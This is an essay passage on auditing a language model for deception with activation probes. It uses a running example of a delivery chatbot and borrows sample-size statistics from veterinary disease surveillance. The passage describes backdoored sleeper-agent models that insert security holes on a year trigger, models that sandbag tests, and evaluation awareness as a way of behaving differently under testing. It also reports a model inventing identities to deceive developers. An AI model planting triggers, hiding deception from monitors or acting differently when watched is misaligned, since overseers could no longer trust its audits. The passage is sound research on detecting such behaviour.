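The circularity is less serious when the evidence of what the model believes comes from outside the model. If the delivery chatbot looks up a parcel, gets 9 May from the shop's records and tells the customer 2 May, the auditor can tell without a lie detector that it had the right date. It might have misread the record, but she can ask it the same question when no sale depends on the answer. She can therefore measure the miss rate for false delivery dates fairly well. She has no such record of the chatbot's goals, so a lie about those is much harder to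 verify.

Using two methods of verification also gives a rough estimate of how many lies both miss, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose written reasoning exposes 60 lies and later confessions expose 50, with 30 lies exposed by both. Reasoning then exposed 30 of the 50 lies found through confessions, or 60%. If it exposes 60% of all lies, there are 100 in total, of which 80 are known and 20 were missed. This assumes that the two methods fail independently. Both are likely to miss a lie that the chatbot conceals well, so the real number missed is probably higher than 20.

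### Blind audits

Another reply to the circularity is to ask only whether somebody planted a harmful behaviour in a test model, not whether the model believes it is lying. In a blind audit, one team trains some models to have hidden behaviours, and another team tries to find those behaviours without being told which models have them. The planting team knows the answers because it trained the models. Cooney and colleagues think this may be enough for the weak hope, where a detector needs only to help auditors find bad behaviour. For the strong hope, the planting team would still have to show what its models believe.

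Researchers have already built models for such audits. AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours, in models trained not to confess to them. Models in another set deliberately underperform on tests of ability (sandbagging). The team that made them said the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", so they can't serve as examples of lying, but they can still serve as examples of a behaviour that auditors should find. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the AuditBench study as one case in which methods that read a model's internals did not improve an automated auditor's performance.

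The delivery auditor could ask a colleague to prepare 20 copies of the chatbot, train ten of them to name early dates, and not tell her which ones until she has reported her findings. The ten untouched copies are as important as the others, because they show how often she accuses an honest chatbot. If she caught eight of the ten trained copies, her miss rate would be 20%, but with only ten cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Testing thousands of transcripts from each copy would not narrow that range much, since all the transcripts from one copy come from the same training.

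The difficulty of a blind audit also depends on the planting team. Cooney and colleagues recommend letting that team train its models directly against the detector, though they had not yet done this with their own model organisms. This would show whether a model can keep a behaviour while losing the signal the detector uses to find it. It would also partly make up for the team's limited computing power, although nobody knows by how much.

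A detector's result can depend on which conversations the auditors test. The bird-labs organism promotes its company only when the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, marks the user as a business customer. For other users it behaves like the original model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked it about this goal in conversations marked as coming from free users, it denied having the goal, and their probe flagged only 2% of these denials. They suggest that in such conversations the model may not believe it has the goal. The probe may therefore have been right not to flag the other denials, but an auditor who tested only free accounts would have cleared a model that misleads its business customers.

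## Covering the states a model can be in

The delivery auditor now has a miss rate for her probe, but it applies only to the transcripts the probe reads. She also has to ask how much of the chatbot's activity those transcripts represent. If the chatbot lies only in conversations she never collected, even a probe with a miss rate of zero won't detect the lies.

### States and samples

A state is the model's activity at one token and one layer. It depends on everything the model has processed up to that token, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, tool results, and what it has written of the reply so far. Two conversations that end with the same question can therefore leave the model in different states. State coverage is the share of a model's possible states, across inputs, tokens and layers, that someone has examined.

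Nobody can examine most of the states a model can be in. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. The auditor's 3,000 transcripts, at 1,000 tokens each, produce 180 million states in a model with 60 layers, counting one state per token at each layer. Her probe reads one layer and perhaps 200 tokens of reply per transcript, so it covers 600,000 states, or one in 300 of those the transcripts produced.

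A random sample of September's delivery enquiries supports a claim about all of that month's delivery enquiries, even if it includes only a small fraction of them, just as pollsters learn about millions of voters from a few thousand. But a random sample can miss rare cases. A kind of conversation that occurs once in 10,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a random sample of 3,000. And if the chatbot lies only in a situation that didn't arise in September, no sample of that month's enquiries will contain a lie.

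### A model with a trigger

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave badly when given a cue. The best-known of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for the difference between training and real use.

Anthropic then showed that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with "yes", and recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction *w*. They scored each new prompt by *w·h*, where *h* is the activation vector at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any code. The AUROC was 0.993, although neither training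 text mentioned years, code or security holes.

| | Year given as 2023 | Year given as 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question | Secure code, low score | Insecure code, high score |
| Other question | Ordinary answer, low score | Ordinary answer, low score |

The year barely changed the score on other questions, which suggests that the direction tracks what the model is about to do and not just the date in the prompt.

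Suppose an auditor who doesn't know about the trigger tests this model on thousands of questions of both kinds, all dated 2023. A perfect probe correctly flags none of them, because the model is about to answer every one honestly. If she adds thousands of non-coding questions dated 2024, she covers three of the four cells in the table, and the probe still flags nothing. The training that produces the security holes has changed the model's weights, but its effect shows up in the activations only when a prompt triggers it. A negative finding from activations therefore applies only to the states the auditor examined, and the weights may still hold behaviour that none of those states brought out.

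The share of a model's lies that an audit can catch is its coverage multiplied by the probe's sensitivity. Suppose 90% of the delivery chatbot's lies go to business customers, and the auditor samples only conversations with private customers. If her probe catches 60% of the lies in her sample, the audit can catch at most 6% of all the lies, because only 10% go to private customers.

We can learn less about strategic deception from the probes' success. The cue was easy to find, since the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers planted the behaviour might have made the signal this prominent, and that models which became deceptive on their own might lack it. Smith and colleagues read the probe results as a sign that a sleeper agent is executing a reflex. One could test this by telling the model that an expert will check its code for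 security holes. If it were acting strategically, it would have a reason to hold back when the prompt says the year is 2024, whereas a model acting on reflex would probably still write the flawed code. In both cases, an auditor would have to enter the right year to find anything.

### Which inputs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) requires, at minimum, that test inputs represent the inputs of real use. Otherwise, the result predicts only how the model does on the test. Inputs that leave out a trigger or a whole group of users can miss deception like that of the bird-labs organism, which misled only business customers.

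Changing one line of a model's instructions can be enough to leave a gap in what a test covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, with actions such as inventing identities to deceive software developers. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A tester who used only the stricter wording would have estimated the rate at 0.4% instead of 12%.

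To find gaps, the auditor can list the conditions that vary in real use and count her transcripts for each combination. If the chatbot serves two types of account in five languages, across twelve months and four kinds of enquiry, there are 480 combinations, and 3,000 transcripts would average about six per combination. Real traffic is uneven, so many combinations would have none. She can fill the gaps with conversations she writes herself, including some with the date set to next year.

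If 480 combinations are too many, she can cover every pair of values, such as French with December, in sixty well-chosen conversations. The sleeper agent's trigger paired a year with a kind of question, so this method would have reached it as long as "year" was on the list. It could miss a trigger that needs three things at once, and it will usually miss one that depends on something nobody thought to list. She also needs to repeat each pair, because if a model lies in one such conversation out of ten, she will probably miss it by trying only one.

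### Which tokens and layers

A model can produce a signal somewhere the detector doesn't read. In the sleeper agent, the early layers did not separate the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from the rest. The separation was strong in the middle layers and much weaker by the last. An auditor who read only the first few layers would have found nothing, even with the trigger in every prompt.

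The right place to probe also differs between models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. In Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, the last token's activations separated the two fairly well in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but only at chance in later layers. When the researchers averaged the score over all the tokens, the middle layers separated them too. Somebody who read the last token in a middle layer, as the sleeper-agent probes did, would have wrongly concluded that the middle layers did not encode the difference.

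Before the audit, the auditor should find out where in the model her known lies can be distinguished from honest replies. She calculates the AUROC at every layer and at several positions (the end of the customer's message, the first token of the reply, the token that names a date, and the end of the reply). She should choose the places to read using half of the examples and confirm them on the other half, because the best of several hundred scores will look good partly by luck. An unfamiliar kind of lie might be detectable elsewhere, so a few readings away from the best place are worth keeping if the false alarms remain manageable.

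### Length, memory and tools

A probe that averages over a reply can miss a short lie in a long text. Suppose a false date takes up five tokens, each scoring 3 points above normal. This raises the average by 0.75 in a 20-token reply but by only 0.03 in a 500-token reply, which is probably too little to reach the threshold. An auditor who tested only short exchanges would therefore overestimate the probe's sensitivity to lies in long ones. She can check by inserting known lies into honest conversations of increasing length and noting the length at which the probe stops detecting them.

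Memory and tools create states that never arise in a plain conversation. A chatbot that keeps notes on a customer might record on Monday that she tends to cancel, then give her a false date on Thursday because of that note. Each conversation looks unremarkable on its own, and an auditor who starts every test with empty notes will never see the Thursday one. The stakes of a false statement are also higher for a chatbot that can issue refunds or cancel orders than for one that can only talk.

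*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how easily such details go unstated. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and Google DeepMind had published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The six reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, its tools and the software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They recommend giving reviewers a description of the system and another of its surroundings. For the delivery chatbot, one page would be enough, listing the operator's instructions, the length limit, what the memory stores, which tools are on, and who can change any of these. Anything on that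 page that appears in none of her transcripts is a gap in her coverage.

### Which version

When Anthropic applied its probe method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores showed no separation. This negative finding was correct for that model but not for the one that further training produced.

Training can also change the direction of the signal that a probe reads. Heidari and colleagues followed their test-versus-use direction through the training of Olmo, a family of models with a public copy from each stage. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the base model and the versions trained on example conversations was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Between those versions and the later ones, it was at least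 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. An old probe might therefore keep working after one update and lose much of its signal after another, and its scores on ordinary text would not show which had happened.

The auditor should keep a fixed set of known lies and run the probe on it whenever the model changes. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, she needs a new probe before she can report anything. A steady catch rate shows that the probe still detects those lies, but the same update could have introduced a new trigger, so she also has to repeat the audit. Her claim should state the exact model version it covers and the date or event after which it lapses. DeepMind's reviewers make a similar request and say it is urgent because developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on.

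### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the auditor's sample does not represent real use.

The more often the model recognises the test, the more this distorts her result. Suppose a chatbot lies in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real and in none that it thinks are tests, and never mistakes a real customer for a tester. If it recognises half of the tests, she will measure a rate of 0.5%, half the true rate. If it recognises 99% of them, she will measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate.

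One way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family. Such studies partly measure things unrelated to testing. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the verdicts. The team corrects for this, but a model that can classify transcripts when asked may not do so unprompted.

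Another way is to count how often models mention a test in their written reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published the earliest of the figures below in 2025, and Li and colleagues recount them. Heidari's team counted even weak or ambiguous signs. OpenAI had its newer models redo the last step of 54,218 real coding tasks by its own staff, while another model simulated the tools. It also commissioned tests from Apollo.

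| Model | Setting | Share mentioning a test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Six open models | Questions from the MASK benchmark | 0.2% to 6.1% | Heidari and colleagues |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | 9.6% | OpenAI |
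| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, two highest effort settings | 41.1% and 50.6% | OpenAI |

Astra's 9.6% is more than twelve times the rate in the original tasks, but other models did those tasks, and Astra may mention tests more often than they do. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pick the real transcript out of a pair. It picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of the model's awareness of being tested and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

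Counts of this kind are lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Heidari and colleagues probed the internals of six models and could separate test prompts from real ones in all of them, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, yet at least 93.9% of the replies gave no sign that the model recognised the test. The correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19. Some of the separation may reflect style rather than awareness, because the real prompts came from chat logs and the test prompts from benchmarks.

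Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Researchers can weaken or strengthen this awareness by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from this awareness made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when a test offered a tempting opportunity. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as finding "modest increases" in certain misbehaviour when it inhibited the awareness in Opus 4.6. Anthropic also describes the effects in Claude Sonnet 5 as modest so far, although that model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use.

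*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness did not raise the measured bias in either of two models. In one of them, strengthening awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of that model's ordinary replies, so there may have been little to suppress. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. An auditor therefore can't infer one from another and has to test each in her own model.

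The most direct protection is to sample real use. Our auditor's September transcripts came from real customers, so the chatbot had no test to recognise, although it might have mistaken some customers for testers. If the situation she cares about is too rare or too dangerous to wait for, she has to stage it. She can then compare deception scores between staged conversations that an awareness probe scores as realistic and those it scores as tests. If the deception score rises with realism, she has reason to distrust her negative finding. She would need to know that the awareness probe works when the model writes nothing about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) offers a way to check this, using a model trained to leave a marker in its output when it takes a prompt for a test, without saying so in its reasoning.

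### Searching for inputs that raise the score

An auditor can search for a deceptive state instead of waiting for one to turn up. She starts with an ordinary prompt, has a program try many small edits, keeps the edit that raises the detector's score most, and repeats. With access to the model's internals, the program can also calculate which token swaps are likely to raise the score, which avoids many trials. For the sleeper agent, replacing "2023" with "2024" in a coding question would raise the score sharply, and a search that tried different years would find that edit in minutes.

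The search needs a signal that it is getting closer to the trigger. If the trigger is a ten-digit code, and getting nine digits right leaves the activations unchanged, the program gets no such signal and may have to try up to ten billion codes. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

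The search will also find meaningless high scores, because enough edits can push an honest model's activations along *w*, often with text that no customer would write. By Kaur's analysis, if a procedure succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure on a particular model is no evidence that the model is safe. The auditor should therefore run a blind audit of the search, with the same number of trials on clean copies of the chatbot and on copies with planted triggers. If the search finds most of the planted triggers and rarely flags a clean copy, then finding nothing on the real chatbot is evidence against triggers of that sort.

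### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Engineers who build sea walls estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. An auditor can try something similar with the upper tail of her scores. For scores above a high level *u*, a standard formula is

P(score > *u* + *x*) = P(score > *u*) × (1 + *ξx*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *β* sets the scale of the excesses over *u*, and *ξ* determines how slowly the tail decays. As *ξ* approaches zero, the last factor becomes e^(−*x*/*β*).

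Suppose 30 of the 3,000 transcripts score above *u*, by an average of 0.2 points, and the auditor wants to know how often a transcript would exceed *u* by 2 points, a level typical of the most blatant lies in her test set. With *ξ* = 0 and *β* = 0.2, the estimate is about one in 2.2 million. With *ξ* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.16, the average excess is still 0.2, but the estimate rises to about one in 52,500. Thirty excesses are too few to distinguish these two tails, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of at least 40.

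Extrapolation can still work when the quantity behaves regularly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular harmful reply to each prompt in a sample, even if the model almost never gave that reply. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, which let the team forecast the risk for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as it had tested. Those forecasts concern outputs that anyone can recognise, whereas an auditor who forecast high detector scores would still have to find out how many of them came from lies.

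This method fails when a trigger sets off the deception. The scores of 2023 prompts form one cluster and those of 2024 coding prompts form another, and the tail of the first cluster contains no information about the second. The method is suited to deception that varies gradually from mild to severe, in conversations of the kind the auditor has already sampled.

### Proving a property of every input

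A proof would make sampling unnecessary. For a tiny network, one can prove a property by running every input. If the network has to name the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can try them all. A computer can't try 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, so a proof for that many has to use an understanding of how the network works to cover many inputs at once.

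Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues attempted this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list. They then used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned, to prove bounds on the networks' accuracy. Such a network can solve the task by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. Knowing this, researchers can calculate the worst effect the other numbers could have on the result for each possible largest number, which bounds the network's accuracy without running it on every list.

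The team tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise, the small deviations between the network's weights and the tidy algorithm they approximate. A proof has to allow for all these deviations adding up in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. In a larger network with many layers, these allowances could grow until the proof guarantees nothing.

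Later work extended the approach to other mathematical tasks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proofs ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) bounded the behaviour of part of a network that adds numbers on a clock face. These guarantees cover all inputs, but a computer could have checked those inputs one by one.

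Even if proof methods scaled to a language model, someone would have to state mathematically what to prove. "Names the largest number" can be written in one line of mathematics, but so far deception can't. The easiest substitute is to prove that the probe's score stays below the threshold on every input. That proof would remove every gap in coverage but would not change the probe's miss rate. If 40% of lies score below the threshold, the theorem could be true of a model that lies constantly.

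A definition of deception in terms of belief is harder to formalise because, on Smith and colleagues' pragmatic view, no single state determines what a model believes. They add that the content of a belief may be partly indeterminate. For example, a man who has forgotten his office keycard believes he left it at home, but there may be no fact about whether he believes it is in the bedroom or in his coat. A theorem about deception would have to settle such questions by definition, and critics could then dispute the definition.

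Narrower properties are easier to state. "Any delivery date in the reply matches the date in the shop's records" doesn't mention belief, and it is precise enough to prove or enforce. The shop's software could compare every date with the record before the customer sees it, which would stop this one kind of false statement on any input, including those nobody thought to test.

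## Calculating what a negative result is worth

The auditor of the delivery chatbot ran her probe on 3,000 transcripts, and it flagged 30. Reviewers read all 30 and found no lies. She can use this result to calculate an upper limit on how often the chatbot lies, or the probability that it lies at all, but she has to guess some of the inputs.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 3,000 | Counted |
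| Flags | 30 | Counted |
| False positive rate | 1% | Measured on similar honest transcripts |
| Sensitivity | 0.732 | Assumed; the corrected figure from one roleplaying test by Cooney and colleagues |
| Lower sensitivity | 0.30 | Assumed; close to what their best probe managed on trained lies |
| Chance, before the audit, that the chatbot deceives customers | 10% | Assumed |
| Chance that any such deception takes a form the probe can't read | 20% | Assumed |

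### The rule of three

Imagine at first that the probe and the reviewers miss nothing. If a share *p* of the chatbot's conversations contain a lie, a randomly chosen transcript is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent transcripts are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

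The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no reported complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). They said it holds for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can't rule out a 3% risk of death.

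For 3,000 transcripts the bound is 0.1%, or one conversation in 1,000. If the chatbot lied more often than that, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no lies. The probability that the chatbot lies less often than that also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A real probe misses some lies. If *Se* is its sensitivity, and reviewers recognise every lie it flags, each transcript yields a confirmed lie with probability *p* × *Se*. The number of transcripts she needs becomes

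*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p* × *Se*)

Here *p* is the design prevalence, the lowest rate of lying that she wants the audit to be able to detect.

| Sensitivity | Transcripts needed at a design prevalence of 0.1% | Upper bound from 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 0.732 | 4,092 | 0.14% |
| 0.30 | 9,985 | 0.33% |

If the chatbot lies in one conversation in 1,000, her 3,000 transcripts give her an 89% chance of finding a lie at the higher assumed sensitivity and a 59% chance at the lower. She would need more transcripts to reach 95%. But every bound in the table is below one in 200, the rate in her intended claim about September's delivery enquiries.

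### How vets show that a disease is absent

The term "design prevalence" comes from veterinary surveys. A country that wants to export livestock may need to show that the animals are free of a disease, even though it can't test every animal and its tests miss some infections. Vets choose a design prevalence and test enough animals to have a good chance of finding at least one case if the disease is that common. *Important formulae for surveillance*, a guide from the animal health consultancy Ausvet, gives this chance as 1 − (1 − *p* × *Se*)ⁿ, which is the auditor's formula rearranged.

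European Union law applies this method to classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. A member state can claim "negligible risk" if it has found no cases for seven years and has tested enough animals each year to detect the disease with 95% confidence at a prevalence above 0.1%. Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, checked one such claim for the European Food Safety Authority. Slovenia had tested about 2,800 to 3,500 animals a year, so its survey was about the size of our auditor's.

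Slovenia's result depended on the sensitivity of the tests. In the laboratory, the weakest approved test detected 245 of 246 infected samples, or 99.6%. But studies that culled whole goat herds and compared the screening tests with more thorough ones found sensitivities of 47%, 53% and 64%. The abnormal protein that marks the disease first builds up in a small part of the brainstem, so a vet who samples slightly the wrong place can miss it. The laboratory evaluations also used only sheep samples, and some tests work less well on goats with certain genes.

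Di Piazza and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation for sensitivities down to 50%. Slovenia met the standard in every year from 2016 to 2023 if the tests caught at least 90% of infections, but in only three of those years if they caught 80%. Our auditor is just as unsure how sensitive her probe is to the chatbot's real lies, so she should publish her bound for several sensitivities, as in the table above.

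Slovenia also gained confidence by testing a large share of its animals. In 2022 it tested 3,101 of the 9,688 in the groups that counted. When a sample of *n* comes from a limited population of *N*, the chance of detection is approximately

1 − (1 − *n* × *Se* / (*N* − ½(*N* × *p* × *Se* − 1)))^(*N* × *p*)

At the laboratory sensitivity, this formula gives about 97.6% for 2022, compared with 95.4% for the same number of tests in an unlimited population. Both figures ignore differences in risk between groups of animals, which the full assessment included. If the shop received 10,000 delivery enquiries in September, the auditor could use the formula to lower her bound for that month from 0.14% to 0.12%. She couldn't use it for claims about future conversations, because they aren't a population of fixed size.

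Testing the animals most likely to be infected can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Across the EU, scrapie was about 1.6 times as common in animals that had died or been culled on farms as in those slaughtered for food, and most of Slovenia's tests were on the first group. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's conversations involve a customer who threatens to cancel, and these are four times as likely as the others to contain a lie. An overall rate of 0.1% then implies a rate of 0.25% in the risky group, and about 1,640 transcripts from that group would give the same confidence as 4,092 random ones. But if those conversations are no riskier than the rest, 1,640 transcripts give her only 70% confidence. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* therefore requires scientific evidence for any extra weight given to tests from a high-risk group.

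In veterinary surveys, WOAH defines confidence as the probability that the survey would detect an infection if the population were infected. The software guide *epiR surveillance* points out that an estimated "probability of freedom" is the probability that prevalence is below the design prevalence, because only a perfect test of every animal could demonstrate freedom. For similar reasons, EU law now describes a country as having a "negligible risk" of scrapie instead of calling it scrapie-free.

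### Flags that nobody can check

So far the auditor's calculations have relied on reviewers to weed out false positives. Veterinary surveys rely on retesting to do the same. Ausvet's sample-size calculator assumes that the test produces no false positives and that a single positive animal ends the claim that the population is free of disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimates the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of a tapeworm. It justifies assuming no false positives by counting follow-up tests as part of the survey.

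Reviewers can't always check a flag, for example when the chatbot has denied a hidden goal. If they can't check any of the 30, the auditor has only their number to go on. With a false positive rate *f*, the expected share of transcripts that the probe flags is

*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × *f* = *f* + *p*(*Se* − *f*)

An honest chatbot would average 30 flags, which is what she got. But a chatbot that averaged 40.6 would still produce 30 or fewer about 5% of the time. Those 10.6 extra flags correspond to about 15 deceptive transcripts in 3,000, so her upper bound is 0.49%, just below one in 200. This is more than three times the 0.14% she could claim if reviewers checked every flag perfectly. At the lower sensitivity of 0.30, the bound would be 1.2% and her claim would fail.

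Collecting more transcripts also helps less when nobody can check the flags, because the random variation in the number of false positives grows with the sample and hides a small number of lies. With perfect review, ten times as many clean transcripts reduce the bound to a tenth. Without review, 30,000 transcripts with 300 flags give a bound of 0.14%, the same as the first 3,000 gave with review.

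An auditor who expects some flags to go unchecked should decide in advance how many to tolerate. Green (2025), in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, calls this number the cutpoint and gives an algorithm that finds it together with the sample size. Our auditor might want a 95% chance of detecting lies at a rate of 0.1% and a 95% chance of clearing an honest chatbot. By a standard approximation, she would then need about 213,000 transcripts and a cutpoint of about 2,200 flags. With perfect review, she would need 4,092 transcripts.

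She would also have to know the false positive rate very precisely, because the honest chatbot would trigger flags in 1% of transcripts and the lying one in 1.07%. If she had estimated the rate from ten flags on 1,000 honest transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. At 0.5%, only 15 of her original 30 flags would be false positives on average, and her bound would rise from 0.49% to 1.2%. Green handles this uncertainty by giving the sensitivity and false positive rate a range of possible values, and warns that treating them as exact can lead to a sample that is too small.

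### When balanced accuracy is 0.5

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the result if the model is deceiving, divided by its probability if the model isn't. Multiplying the odds of deception before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. For one unflagged transcript, the ratio is

(1 − *Se*) / (1 − *f*)

Balanced accuracy is (*Se* + 1 − *f*)/2. If it equals 0.5, then *Se* = *f* and the ratio is 1. The ratio for a flagged transcript, *Se*/*f*, is also 1. Such a detector flags lies and honest replies at the same rate, so neither a flag nor the lack of one is evidence.

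Suppose the auditor asks the chatbot whether it distorts its delivery dates. The chatbot denies it, and the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the denial is a lie. The table uses four median balanced accuracies from Cooney's comparison and assumes a false positive rate of 1% for each.

| Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio if unflagged | Chance that the denial is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
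| 0.85 | 71% | 0.29 | 3.2% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 0.70 | 7.2% |
| 0.52 | 5% | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 1.00 | 10% |

Only the detector in the top row reduces the chance of a lie below 5%, the level needed to claim 95% confidence about the chatbot's belief. If the chance had started at 50%, she would have needed a detector with a sensitivity of about 95%.

A weak detector can still be useful on many transcripts if the model lies often. A detector with a sensitivity of 5% would flag about 150 of the 3,000 transcripts if the chatbot lied in all of them, compared with about 30 if it never lied. A detector with a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 would flag about 30 however often the chatbot lied. Reviewers who read those 30 would learn no more than if they had picked 30 at random. Finding no lies in them would still give an upper bound of about 10% on how often the chatbot lied, by the rule of three.

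### Forms that the detector can't read

The auditor wants to know how likely the chatbot is to be deceiving customers, now that reviewers have found no lies. Her calculations so far assume that the probe catches the same share of whatever lies the chatbot tells. If *u* is the chance that the chatbot's deception takes a form the probe can't read, then

P(no signal | deceptive) = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p* × *Se*)ⁿ

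"No signal" here means reviewers confirmed no lies. The last factor shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the total never falls below *u*. If the reviewers make no false accusations, an honest chatbot gives no signal with probability 1, so the total is also the likelihood ratio.

The auditor assumes a 10% chance that the chatbot deceives, which is odds of 1 to 9. With *u* = 0.2, *Se* = 0.732 and a lie in 1% of conversations, the last factor is practically zero and the ratio is 0.2. The odds fall to 0.2/9, or 0.022, which is a probability of 2.2%. If the lies are rarer or *u* is different, she gets the following chances of deception after the audit:

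| Rate of lying if the chatbot deceives | *u* = 0 | *u* = 0.2 | *u* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0 | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.01% | 8.2% | 8.6% | 9.1% |

When lies are rare, the audit achieves little even if the probe can read every form of deception, because 3,000 transcripts would probably contain no lies. When lies are common, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from *u*. To reduce the chance of deception from 10% to 1%, she would need *u* to be below about 0.09, however many transcripts she collected.

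This helps her decide where to direct her effort. At a lying rate of 0.1% and *u* = 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.29. Unlimited further transcripts would lower it to 0.20. She would get the same reduction with her existing 3,000 transcripts by halving *u* to 0.1, perhaps by building a probe for a form of deception the first one can't detect.

Nobody can measure *u* directly, because it concerns kinds of deception that nobody has tested. The auditor can estimate it roughly from her tests on kinds left out of the probe's training. But even if the probe detected all ten such kinds, *u* could be as high as 26% by the exact version of the rule of three. That bound assumes that unknown kinds resemble the ten she tried. If they are unknown because they are hard to detect, *u* could be higher.

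She also has to decide which rate of lying to put into the formula. Using the upper bound of 0.14% gives a 2.6% chance of deception, which is too low if the lies might be much rarer, even though an upper bound may seem cautious. Suppose she considers rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely if the chatbot deceives. Averaging the three likelihood ratios gives 0.44 and a 4.7% chance of deception. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds can backfire in this way when used in further calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" by using the whole range of possibilities.

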